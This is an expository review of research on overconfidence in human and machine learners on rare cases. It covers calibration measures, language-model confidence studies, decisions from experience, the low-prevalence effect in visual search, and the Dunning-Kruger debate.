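# Overconfidence in learners that have mastered common cases but not rare ones

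## The claim and how confidence is measured

People and machines that learn from experience usually become good at common situations before rare ones. For example, a driver in a mild climate may handle dry roads well after a year but never have driven on ice. The worry is that practice on dry roads also makes this driver more confident about driving on ice, where that practice helps little. Overconfidence is most serious for rare hazards, the rare cases in which a mistake does great harm. An overconfident driver does not slow down, and an overconfident diagnostic program does not warn the doctors who rely on it to look again.

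A common case is a situation a learner has encountered often, and a rare case is one the learner has seldom encountered. The intermediate stage is the period when a learner's accuracy is high on common cases but still low on rare ones. The driver above is in this stage, while a beginner who still stalls at junctions has yet to reach it and someone who has driven through twenty northern winters is past it.

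American crash records are partly consistent with the worry. Eisenberg and Warner (2005), in *Effects of snowfalls on motor vehicle collisions, injuries, and fatalities*, linked 1.4 million fatal crashes between 1975 and 2000 to daily weather. Snow days had 7% fewer fatal crashes than dry days, but 23% more crashes with non-fatal injuries. The rate of fatal crashes on the first snowy day of the year was 14% higher than on other snowy days, and 34% higher for elderly drivers. Perhaps people who had not seen snow for months relied too much on their dry-road habits. But the records contain no measure of confidence, and rusty skills or summer tyres would produce the same rise. Elderly drivers have also lived through more first snows than anyone else, so their larger rise is hard to explain by inexperience alone.

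### Three separate claims

The worry bundles together three claims, and any of them could be true while another is false.

The overconfidence claim is that a learner's average confidence on rare cases exceeds its accuracy on them. A learner is evidence against the claim if its confidence drops on rare cases at least as much as its accuracy does. The claim doesn't specify a cause, so it also covers a driver who was as overconfident on the first day of driving as at the end of the year.

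The spillover claim is that learners become more confident on rare cases because they become more competent on common ones. One way to test it is to compare two drivers who have each had the same two icy mornings, where one has ten times as much practice on dry roads. If both are equally confident on ice, the claim fails for them. It also fails if confidence on ice was already high before any practice, or if it grows with time at the wheel whether or not dry-road driving improves.

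The peak claim is that the rare-case gap, which is average confidence on rare cases minus accuracy on rare cases, is largest at the intermediate stage and later shrinks. A gap that narrowed steadily from the start of learning, or kept widening throughout training, would count against the claim. The invented figures below show a learner for which the overconfidence and peak claims both hold.

| Stage | Accuracy, common cases | Accuracy, rare cases | Confidence, rare cases | Rare-case gap |
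|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Intermediate | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Expert | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The later fall in the peak claim is close to arithmetic. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so the gap cannot exceed 1 minus accuracy, which is 0.15 for the expert in the table. A large gap must therefore shrink in any learner that eventually masters its rare cases. The claimed rise from beginner to intermediate could easily turn out to be false. Accuracy on rare cases hardly changes between those two stages, so the gap grows only if confidence does. Even then, something other than competence on common cases might cause the growth, so the table alone cannot establish the spillover claim.

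### Confidence in outputs, statements and behaviour

Confidence is the probability that a learner assigns to being right. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they infer it in three ways. The first is output probability. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, computes a probability for each category, and its output probability is the one for the category it picks. Language models produce a similar number for the option letter or word they output. The second is stated probability, which is the learner's reply to a question such as "how sure are you?" The third is behaviour, such as the speed at which a driver enters a bend, a bet, or answering when it was possible to abstain.

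The three measures of confidence can agree. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) described studies in which people were wrong on about 20% of the answers they called certain, yet were willing to risk money on that certainty. Both their stated confidence and their bets were too high.

The three forms of confidence agree less consistently in language models. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, measured all three on the same questions. Four models answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence. Later, each model saw its own answer again and either committed to it or abstained. Output probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than the stated ratings did. The ratings mostly predicted whether the model would commit to its answer. In one extreme case, a model rated its confidence at 100 on more than 98%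 of a set of hard exam questions, although all four models got less than half of that set right.

Behaviour can differ from the other two because it depends on a threshold as well as on confidence, so two learners with the same confidence can act differently. A driver may take an icy bend fast because they trust the tyres, or because they are late for work and willing to take the risk. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, modelled the chance that a language model abstains as an S-shaped function of its confidence, with the difficulty of the question as a second input. From the fitted curve they estimated the threshold, which is the confidence at which the model was equally likely to answer or abstain. One model abstained less often when they strengthened an internal confidence signal and more often when they weakened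 it.

Stated confidence also depends on how the question is worded. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared the estimates of success that 12 language models gave when asked about their confidence, their ability or the effort a task would take. On standard tasks, one Llama model was 25 points overconfident when asked about confidence and 12 points underconfident when asked about effort. A gap between confidence and accuracy on rare cases may therefore not hold for other measures of confidence. For example, a peak in stated confidence may not appear in output probabilities or behaviour.

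### The measures

Calibration is agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are right. Wang (2023), in *Calibration in Deep Learning*, gives a medical example: if a calibrated program puts the chance of a disease at 70% for many patients, about 70% of them have it. The usual summary of departures from this ideal is expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts N answers into bins by confidence, compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin, and averages the differences in proportion to the number of answers nₘ in each bin m:

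ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × | accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ |

The result depends somewhat on where the evaluator draws the bins, as Wang warns. The Brier score needs none. It is the mean squared distance between the confidence cᵢ in answer i and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better for both measures. A learner can improve its Brier score by being better calibrated, and also by giving more confidence to the answers that turn out right. The rare-case gap drops the square and takes in only the R rare cases:

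rare-case gap = (1 / R) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ), summed over rare cases

A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence, a difference that disappears from ECE and the Brier score.

Overall scores can look excellent while confidence on rare cases is badly wrong. In an example from Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks*, a model has a confidence of 0.7 in every answer. It is right on 50% of one group of cases and on 90% of another group of equal size. Overall it is right 70% of the time and its ECE is exactly 0, yet it is overconfident by 0.2 on the harder group and underconfident by 0.2 on the easier one. The masking is worse when the groups are unequal. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, each with confidence 0.9, and is right on 891 of 990 common cases and 4 of 10 rare ones. Its ECE is 0.005 and its rare-case gap is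 0.5. (Ten cases are also very few: the standard error of the accuracy on them is about 15 points.)

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a learner had more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In Kumaran's experiment, AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.80 for output probabilities and between 0.53 and 0.65 for ratings on a scale of ten verbal classes. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so a learner with confidence 0.99 in every right answer and 0.98 in every wrong one has a perfect AUROC, even though it is very overconfident whenever it is wrong. Researchers also use AUROC to measure how well a program tells unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, and a high score on that task does not imply good ranking of right and wrong answers.

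### Rare cases and unseen ones

The driver in the opening example has never encountered ice, so ice is strictly an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, a kind of input absent from the training data. After two icy mornings it would be a rare case. A learner has some evidence about its rare cases, and an evaluator can set a few aside to measure accuracy on them, but an OOD input may have no right answer. If someone shows a picture of a tractor to a classifier whose only labels are dog breeds, every answer is wrong, and the useful test is whether the classifier can flag the picture as unfamiliar.

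The same kind of picture can be a rare case for one classifier and OOD for another, even when their training samples came from the same source. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) models each category of data as a mixture of subpopulations, some of them very infrequent. A sample of n examples then includes some subpopulations exactly once and misses others. For a subpopulation with frequency 1/n, the chance of missing it is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37% in a large sample.

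### Rarity or difficulty?

The overconfidence claim is well supported for fully trained classifiers. Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in an earlier paper also titled *Beyond Confidence*, found that predictions on atypical inputs and rare classes were less accurate and more overconfident, both in image classifiers and in language models that classified text. Xiong and colleagues tested 504 image classifiers on images from dense and sparse regions of the data, matched so that average confidence was about the same. Accuracy differed significantly between the two groups in over 80% of the models, and most models were less accurate on the images from sparse regions. *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance* (2025) describes the pattern as well documented.

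In the study of 504 classifiers, more accurate models also tended to show a larger bias, as we would expect if the spillover claim were true. But the study compared finished models that differed in design as well as accuracy, so it cannot show how confidence changes while one model learns.

The larger problem is that rare cases are often also harder, and overconfidence tends to grow with difficulty regardless of how common a case is. Psychologists have found that people are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, which they call the hard-easy effect. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, produced this effect in 11 language models by varying difficulty and almost nothing else. The models guessed the age at which a person of a given sex and current age would die, and stated the chance that the guess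 would fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probabilities came from life tables. For the 1-year margin, average confidence was 34.2% and the real chance was 9.6%; for the 20-year margin, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. The effect was much weaker in the five reasoning models than in the other six. Rarity has no obvious role in this result, since the subject matter is the same at every margin.

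Some of the hard-easy effect is a by-product of how researchers calculate it. Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, writes d for the proportion correct on a test and f for average confidence, so that overconfidence is f − d. Across many tests,

cov(d, f − d) = cov(d, f) − var(d)

and a negative result is a hard-easy effect. A student who fills in confidence ratings without reading the questions has cov(d, f) = 0 and always shows the effect. So does a judge with perfect calibration on every single question, because good luck on a short test raises d and lowers f − d by the same amount. Merkle concludes that the effect cannot distinguish good judges from bad ones.

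Evaluators of rare cases can avoid part of this problem. The perfect judge looks overconfident on hard tests only because researchers order the tests by the judge's own scores, which depend partly on luck. If they choose the rare cases by frequency before seeing any scores, luck is as likely to raise the judge's score as to lower it, so its expected gap is zero. But the careless student will still look more overconfident on whichever set is harder.

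A learner may also be overconfident on hard cases because it cannot recognise them. *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence* describes an observer that reasons correctly but does not know how difficult each trial is. The observer averages over the possible difficulties, so it is too confident on hard trials and not confident enough on easy ones. Similarly, a driver who cannot tell black ice from wet tarmac may have the right level of confidence on average over all dark, shiny stretches of road, but far too much on the few that are frozen.

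The choice of test questions also distorts measures of overconfidence. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, reviewed 130 sets of results on general-knowledge questions. Average confidence was .73 both where experimenters had picked the questions and where they had drawn them at random from a defined field. Overconfidence was .09 with picked questions and .01 with random ones. Among hard sets with the same accuracy, overconfidence was still higher with picked questions (.10) than with random ones (.05). An evaluator who builds a rare-case test from memorable failures is picking questions in the same way, and will tend to find a gap between confidence and accuracy.

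A class's difficulty does not always match its rarity. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) examined 29 kinds of object that appeared fewer than 10 times in a training set of about 15 million captioned pictures. The model still reached at least 50% accuracy on 12 of them, and its accuracy on the six kinds that appeared exactly once ranged from 0 to 82%. *Beyond Static Costs* (2026) reports that aeroplanes and cars were easy for an image classifier and dogs and horses were hard, regardless of how many examples of each it had. For this reason, *Divide, Weight, and Route* (2025) criticises the common practice of using class frequency as a stand-in for difficulty.

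Yuksekgonul and colleagues prove that, in a simple two-category model with bell-shaped data, overconfidence increases with an input's distance from the centre of the data, and does so more steeply when the training sample is smaller. Difficulty cannot explain this, because distant inputs in that model are easier to label on average, with true probabilities further from one half. But they are rarer, and errors in the fitted weights affect their predictions more. How far this result carries over to large networks is an open question.

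The cleanest experimental approach is to choose at random which cases are rare. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022) did this with CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, which form 20 groups. In each group, the researchers kept 500 training pictures of one class, 250 of the next, and so on down to 31. They shuffled the order of the classes so that a class's rarity did not depend on what it depicted. They were studying how fast a network learns an example, but the same design would work equally well for measuring confidence.

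Even with random assignment, the cause of the gap is ambiguous, because having fewer training pictures also makes a class harder for the learner. An evaluator can test for this by adding common cases that the learner gets wrong just as often, such as badly blurred photographs of familiar things. If confidence is equally high on the blurred and rare pictures, low accuracy is enough to explain the gap, but if it is higher on the rare ones, rarity itself contributes.

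## How people judge rare events from experience

A driver can go round the same blind bend hundreds of times without meeting a car on the wrong side of the road. If a hazard has probability p on each trip, and trips are independent, the chance of never meeting it in n trips is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 1-in-1,000 hazard and 500 trips, this is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. The table shows the records a large group of drivers would have at different levels of experience.

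| Encounters | Never met the hazard | Met it once | Met it at least twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 500 | 61% | 30% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 15% | 80% |

If the true rate of danger is 1 in 1,000 encounters, 61% of drivers will have a clean record after 500 encounters. Drivers who estimated the rate from their own records would then put it at zero in 61% of cases, at twice the true rate in 30%, and at four times the true rate or more in 9%. The average of these estimates equals the true rate, although every individual estimate is wrong. A clean record of this length makes a high rate unlikely, but it cannot distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from zero. When hazards come in clusters, as ice does, even more people have clean records for the same average rate.

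Underestimating how often a hazard occurs is a different error from being overconfident when it does. A driver may know exactly how often the road freezes and still overrate their skill on ice. In practice the two errors compound each other, because a driver who does not expect ice has no reason to slow down for it.

### Decisions from experience

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) reports an experiment on whether people act on such lopsided records. Each of the 100 students faced three of six pairs of gambles. Half the students read the payoffs and probabilities. The other half saw two unmarked buttons, and each press showed one outcome drawn at random from that button's gamble. They could press as often as they liked at no cost, and then chose one gamble to play for real money.

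In the pair that most resembles a hazard, students chose between a sure loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The sure loss was slightly better on average. Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who pressed the buttons. Across the six pairs, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points in how often they chose the option with the better average payoff. Every difference was in the direction expected if people who learn from experience give rare outcomes too little weight, and all but one were statistically significant.

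The students who learned from experience pressed the two buttons a median of only 15 times in total, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability would predict. In the pair with the sure loss, all 12 students who saw the large loss less often than expected took the gamble, but only 6 of the other 13 did. Recent presses also seemed to influence choices more than earlier ones. The average payoffs in the second half of a student's presses predicted 75% of final choices, and those in the first half predicted 59%. The rare outcomes in this experiment had probabilities between 2.5% and 20%, much higher than those of most serious hazards.

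Experience can make people more willing to take a risk even when they know the odds. Erev's *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* describes an experiment in which people chose 25 times between a sure loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. Both options had the same average loss, and the participants had read the probabilities. In the first five rounds, they saw no results and chose the sure loss 51% of the time. After five rounds with feedback, they took the gamble 65% of the time. The gamble had about a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of producing no loss in five rounds. By contrast, when Kahneman and Tversky asked people in 1979 to choose once between a sure loss of 5 and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000, only 20% took the gamble.

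### The dispute over sampling error

People who choose as if rare events were less likely than they are may have reasoned correctly from samples that happened to contain too few of them. Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, distinguished three ways a rare event could lose its influence. The sample may contain it too rarely, which is sampling error. People may misjudge how often they saw it, or they may judge this correctly and still give it too little weight when they choose.

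Fox and Hadar blamed sampling error almost entirely. If 100 people each draw eight times from a gamble with a 2.5% chance of a prize, about 82 of them see no prize, so it is sensible for them to prefer another gamble. When Fox and Hadar reanalysed the 2004 data using the frequencies each student had seen, most choices fitted prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's model in which people give small probabilities too much weight. They also repeated the experiment with 46 students and asked them to estimate the probabilities. The median correlation between the estimates and the observed frequencies was .97. Prospect theory correctly predicted 63% of choices when they applied it to the students' estimates, a modest improvement on the 50% expected from guessing, but only 40% when they applied it to the true probabilities.

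People may also fail to learn that an outcome is possible. In *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience*, Hadar and Fox found that people whose samples matched the true probabilities, and who then learned which outcomes were possible, favoured gambles with a small chance of a large gain, as people usually do when they read the odds. A driver who has never heard of black ice cannot take it into account, but one who has heard of it may give it a lot of weight even without having encountered it.

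Sampling error does not seem to explain the whole effect. Hau, Pleskac and colleagues (2008) found that the effect became smaller with large samples but persisted. In *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Barron and Ursino (2013) gave students a fully representative sample by having them draw every ball from two boxes of 100, one at a time, with paper to keep a tally. One box held a few large prizes and the other held many small ones. The researchers had set the small prize separately for each student so that the boxes would be about equally attractive. They then refilled the boxes and let the student choose one for a single paid draw. Of the students who had drawn every ball, 38% chose the box with the large prizes, compared with 56% of those who had read the odds.

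In a second experiment, Barron and Ursino had 24 students choose 100 times between a sure loss of 3 and a 15% chance of losing 20. Everyone saw the results of both options in every round, with the same 15 losses of 20 in the same order. The students took the gamble 74% of the time. Yet in the last 50 rounds, they estimated the chance of losing 20 at 27% on average, when that loss had come up in only about 16% of rounds so far. A researcher who looked only at their estimates would have thought them cautious, even though their choices looked reckless.

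The timing of the losses weakens part of this result. Only five losses came in the last 50 rounds, when the gamble lost an average of 2 points a round and was the better choice. In the first 50 rounds it lost an average of 4 points a round, but the overall figures imply that the students still took it about 68% of the time. So they seem to have given the losses too little weight, although 24 people is a small sample.

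One possible reason is that people base each choice on only a few of their memories. *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption* (Erev, Cohen and Yakobi, 2022) compared two models of repeated choice. In one, a person keeps a running average of each option's payoffs, with more weight on recent ones. In the other, the person averages a small random sample of past rounds. The sampling model better predicted how 157 of 246 participants would respond to a change in payoffs. Erev and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove people literally draw memories at random.

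Erev also reports direct evidence that people don't just follow the latest results. After a rare and extreme outcome, people were least likely to make the choice it favoured about three rounds later, and most likely to make it 11 to 16 rounds later. Someone who relied mainly on recent rounds would show the opposite pattern. Erev proposes that people look for past moments that resemble the present one. Few past moments resemble the aftermath of a rare loss, so people have very little to go on right after one.

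Sampling error probably explains most of the original effect, and something else seems to affect repeated choices. The size of the effect also varies widely between experiments, and in some it is reversed.

Whether sampling error is the whole cause matters for the claim that overconfidence on rare cases is worst at the intermediate stage. If it is, enough experience removes the problem. After 5,000 encounters, more than 99% of drivers will have met a 1-in-1,000 hazard. But if people consult only a dozen or so memories at a time, experience helps much less. A random sample of 13 memories is about 99% likely to contain no 1-in-1,000 event, even if the person has met that event many times.

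### Missing rare targets in visual search

Radiologists and airport baggage screeners look for things that are almost never there. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, give the incidence of breast cancer in Australia as about 115 per 100,000. Psychologists imitate this work in the lab by asking people to search displays for a target, such as a letter T among many Ls. The target's prevalence is the share of displays that contain it. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) write in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that reducing prevalence alone can raise the share of targets people miss from 10% to 30% or 40%.

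People could miss more targets because they see them less well, or because they demand more evidence before they report one. Signal detection theory separates the two. In its simplest version, each display gives the searcher an amount of evidence x. The values of x follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 when there is no target and on d′ when there is one. The distance d′ is the searcher's sensitivity. The searcher answers "present" when x exceeds a threshold k, the decision criterion. If the prevalence is π, the threshold that produces the fewest errors is

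k = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln((1 − π)/π)

If d′ is 3 and the prevalence falls from 50% to 2%, the best threshold rises from 1.5 to 2.8. A searcher who adopts the higher threshold misses 42% of targets instead of 7%, and raises a false alarm on 0.3% of clean displays instead of 7%. The searcher's eyesight is no worse, and the total number of errors falls because nearly all displays are clean. But this threshold is best only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. At 2% prevalence, a miss would have to be 49 times as bad as a false alarm to bring the best threshold back to 1.5, a ratio that does not seem unreasonable for a bomb or a tumour.

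This ideal searcher is perfectly calibrated over all displays, but it also has a large rare-case gap. On displays with a target, its average confidence is about 0.84 and its accuracy is 0.58. The rare cases are hard to recognise, just as black ice is hard to tell from wet tarmac. An evaluator who defines rare cases by their correct answer will therefore find a gap even in a learner that uses its evidence perfectly. To avoid this, the evaluator can define rare cases by something that does not reveal the answer, such as an unusual type of bag.

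The evidence points mainly to a change in the threshold. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons between low and medium prevalence from 29 publications. At low prevalence, the threshold moved towards "absent" by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). The average change in sensitivity was 0.13 and could easily have been zero. The true shift in threshold may be smaller, because shifts tended to be larger in small studies, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include.

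Feedback seems to make the problem worse. The shift was 0.97 standard deviations larger in experiments that told people after every display whether they were right, although the confidence interval for this difference ran from 0.08 to 1.86. A likely reason is that, when targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Caruso and colleagues also cite a road-hazard detection experiment by Song and Wolfe in which the low-prevalence effect appeared only with feedback. This partly supports the spillover claim, that success on common cases raises confidence on rare ones, since people who hear that they are right about displays without a target become less ready to report one. But these experiments varied feedback and prevalence, not competence on the common cases.

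### Probe trials and wandering minds

If people miss targets because they expect so few, adding more might help. Many airports do this with Threat Image Projection, software that inserts a fictitious weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag and tells the screener afterwards. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea with students who searched for letters. Probe trials are extra displays that the researchers know contain a target. When the researchers scattered 50 probes among 250 ordinary displays, 10% of which contained a target, the students found more of the targets in the ordinary displays.

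The benefit did not spread to other targets. In a second experiment, students searched for a T or an O. When all the probes contained the same letter, students became better at finding that letter but not the other. The reason, according to eye tracking in a third experiment, was that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter that most probes contained. They inspected about as many items before answering "absent" with probes (16.8) as without them (16.5), but the share of targets they found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

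A fourth experiment gave some students probes without feedback. They still improved on the letter that appeared in most of the probes, which suggests that probes work mainly by making a particular target seem less rare. Feedback also raised overall accuracy. This result is compatible with the harmful effect of feedback in the meta-analysis, because feedback in this experiment followed only the probes, and every probe contained a target.

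Rehearsing one rare hazard may therefore leave people unprepared for another. But a T and an O have almost nothing in common, and the benefit of probes may transfer better between similar hazards. In earlier work by Wolfe and colleagues, blocks of practice with guns and knives helped people find other guns and knives.

Chen and Howe were less successful with a similar method. They compared two ways of reading the same number of displays. In the first, two people examined every ordinary display, as in Australian breast screening. In the second, only one person examined each ordinary display, and extra displays raised the prevalence of targets to 44%. With the extra displays, people found more targets but probably raised more false alarms. A second experiment with blobs that imitated tumours gave a similar result, and sensitivity was about the same under both methods. Chen and Howe had hoped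 to justify a clinical trial but advised against one. However, they tested only seven pairs of initial readers in each experiment, and improving on two readers is harder than improving on one reader without extra displays.

A simpler explanation for the misses is boredom. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people each search 1,420 displays for a coloured T, which appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays. After a quarter of the displays, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the task or something else. People whose minds had wandered missed more targets, and on displays with a target, minds wandered more often when targets were rare. The statistical model that best explained the misses included mind wandering but not prevalence.

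The evidence in this paper is weaker than its title suggests. Models that included prevalence did only slightly worse, and in one analysis prevalence still had a clear direct effect. Dewis and colleagues conclude that prevalence probably acts both directly and through mind wandering. They also gave no feedback after searches, so that people would not connect their errors with their wandering thoughts. The criterion tends to shift less without feedback, so there may have been a smaller shift to explain in their experiment. They also observed mind wandering without controlling it, so being tired or unmotivated might have made people drift off and, separately, miss targets.

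### Do people grow out of it?

Training does not seem to remove the tendency to miss more targets when targets are rare. Both Becker and colleagues and Chen and Howe cite experiments that found this tendency in radiologists and airport security officers. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference in its size between professionals and novices. They also describe an experiment by Lyu and colleagues on recognising cancerous blood cells, where feedback given when these cells were rare made both novices and experts more reluctant to report one. The lack of a significant difference does not prove that the two groups are equally affected, and professionals may still find more targets overall.

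This makes it hard to treat the problem as a passing phase. A baggage screener who is almost always right about harmless bags but misses a third of the weapons is in the intermediate stage, even after 20 years in the job, and may never leave it because real weapons stay rare. The problem can also begin early. In Erev's example, people moved towards the risky option after five rounds of feedback, when they were still far from skilled.

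The peak claim could still be true of hazards that people eventually meet often enough to master. To test it, researchers would have to follow the same people from their first attempts to mastery and record their confidence throughout, which none of these experiments did.

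## Confidence and accidents as people gain skill

*Overconfidence among beginners* (Sanchez and Dunning, 2018) measured people's confidence from their first attempts at an unfamiliar task. In four of the six studies, participants learned by trial and error to perform tasks such as diagnosing invented "zombie diseases" from physical symptoms. A symptom made a disease more or less likely without proving it, so even a perfect student would have made mistakes. According to *The Evolution of Cognitive Biases in Human Learning* (Park, 2021), participants judged 60 cases one at a time, stated the probability that each answer was right, and received immediate feedback.

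Accuracy improved slowly and steadily. Confidence surged after a few cases, levelled off, and then began to rise again. Sanchez and Dunning call the surge a "beginner's bubble". Duke, in *Bad News in the Event of a Zombie Apocalypse*, quotes figures from a *Harvard Business Review* article about the research. At the start, participants were right 55% of the time and estimated 50%, so they were slightly underconfident. A little later, they were right less than 60% of the time and estimated 73%, so they were overconfident by more than 13 points.

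Sanchez and Dunning attribute the surge in confidence to mistaken theories that people formed after seeing only a few cases. Such theories can easily arise by chance. If a rash is equally common in two diseases, it doesn't help tell them apart. Yet among the first five patients with a rash, there is a 37.5% chance that at least four have the same disease. With six such symptoms, each seen in five patients and independent of the others, the chance that at least one looks this informative is 94%. Later cases contradict some of these theories, which would explain why confidence stops rising for a while.

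The surge starts before the intermediate stage, because people who are right less than 60% of the time have not yet mastered the common cases. It therefore doesn't show that overconfidence on rare cases is worst at the intermediate stage, although the pattern looks similar. These studies also tested how people theorise from very little evidence, and they did not separate rare cases from common ones.

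According to Park, average overconfidence kept growing in all four versions of the task and in two later repeats, even when a payment scheme rewarded people for honest estimates. The claim that overconfidence peaks implies that it eventually shrinks, although 60 cases may be too few for that to happen.

Park adds that the confidence curves from all six versions were almost identical, although participants were more accurate in some versions than in others. Confidence seemed to depend on how many cases people had seen, and hardly at all on how many they had got right. This is indirect evidence against the spillover claim, that confidence on rare cases rises because people become more competent on common ones.

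The other two studies looked at financial literacy across adult life. Self-ratings rose sharply among young adults, levelled off, and rose again in late adulthood, while actual knowledge rose slowly throughout. These results concern overconfidence in general, and differences between generations could partly explain them. Park also cites work by Hoffman and Burks on truckers. As the truckers gained experience, their estimates of their weekly mileage rose and then fell, while their actual mileage kept rising. This pattern is closer to the claimed peak, but it does not concern rare hazards.

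### A randomised test of a little knowledge

Hong, Son and Kim (2026), in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, controlled how much people knew by randomly assigning 86 students to three groups before asking them to diagnose illnesses from symptoms. One group had no medical information, one studied a sheet of diseases and symptoms for five minutes, and one kept the sheet throughout. For each case, the students chose among four illnesses and rated their confidence from 25% to 100%, then repeated this twice as more symptoms appeared.

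The students who had studied the sheet for five minutes were overconfident by about 33 points on average, compared with 16 points for those without a sheet and 6 points for those who kept it. The five-minute group was both more confident and 9 points less accurate than either of the others. Its lower accuracy accounts for more than half of the difference in overconfidence between it and the group without a sheet.

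In a second round with new cases, the three groups were about equally accurate, but the five-minute group was still the most overconfident, at 31 points compared with 19 and 12 for the other two. This time the students could ask to see more symptoms. Consistent with its higher stated confidence, the five-minute group asked at the first opportunity in 42% of cases, while the other two groups asked in 60%.

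This is the best experimental evidence for a peak at a middling level of knowledge, but the peak is in overall confidence, as in the zombie task. The group with the smallest gap could also look things up during the test, so it may have been well calibrated more because of the reference sheet than because it was at a later stage of learning. Hong and colleagues cite one study that concerns rare cases more directly, in which highly confident physicians made more diagnostic errors than their less confident colleagues and spent less time considering rarer conditions. This is consistent with the overconfidence claim, but the study compares different doctors and cannot show how any of them became so confident.

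### The Dunning-Kruger effect

A popular internet graph, usually labeled the Dunning-Kruger effect, shows confidence rising sharply to a peak called "Mt. Stupid" after a little learning and then collapsing. McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, point out that the graph does not come from data. The real effect comes from a 1999 paper by Justin Kruger and David Dunning, who compared people of different ability at a single moment. Participants took a test and guessed their score or rank. The weakest quarter greatly overestimated themselves, while the strongest quarter slightly underestimated themselves.

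Kruger and Dunning proposed that people who lack a skill make errors and also fail to notice them. For example, someone who cannot write a grammatical sentence also cannot tell whether a sentence is grammatical.

Critics reply that regression to the mean would produce much the same pattern. When two measures are only loosely related, people with extreme values on one tend to have less extreme values on the other. Let x be a person's true percentile, m the average self-estimate over everyone, and b a number below 1 that describes how closely self-estimates follow performance. Then

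average self-estimate at x = m + b(x − 50)

In one of the 1999 studies, m was about 65, because most people thought they were better than average. The table shows the formula's predictions for this value and a lower one, with b set to 0.3 for illustration.

| Group | True percentile | Self-estimate, m = 65 | Error | Self-estimate, m = 35 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest quarter | 12.5 | 54 | +41 | 24 | +11 |
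| Strongest quarter | 87.5 | 76 | −11 | 46 | −41 |

The middle columns reproduce the classic effect, although weak and strong performers estimate themselves in exactly the same way. The last two columns represent a test that everyone finds hard. McIntosh and Della Sala describe one by Burson and colleagues, who made quiz questions harder by demanding very precise answers. The worst performers then judged themselves fairly accurately and the best greatly underestimated themselves, a reversal that the dual burden cannot explain.

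As with the hard-easy effect, luck makes the problem worse if researchers use the same test score to rank people and to measure their errors.

Dunning (2022) answered in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* that the effect remains when researchers avoid this double use of the score. Feld and colleagues, for example, sorted economics students by their grades in earlier courses and found a somewhat smaller effect. Dunning also cited two studies of more than 3,500 people each, in which the errors best fitted a model where poor performers were worse at judging their own answers.

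Measuring skill on a separate set of trials does not settle the dispute, because it removes luck from the test scores but does not remove the noise in self-estimates. *Skill and self-knowledge* reports an experiment that used this method and still found that weaker people overestimated themselves more. When the researchers separated the possible causes, nearly all of the effect came from performance scores and almost none from differences in self-insight. McIntosh and Della Sala describe an earlier experiment in which people pointed at dots on a touchscreen. The researchers gave less accurate people bigger dots, so that everyone hit about half. The less accurate people still had poorer insight into which attempts had succeeded, but they no longer overestimated their success more than the others did.

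Poor performers seem to have somewhat less insight, but regression seems to produce most of the famous pattern. The practical danger does not depend on the cause. Dunning cites a class of 95 medical students who learned cardiopulmonary resuscitation. Of the 36 who failed the assessment, only three realised it before they saw a video of themselves.

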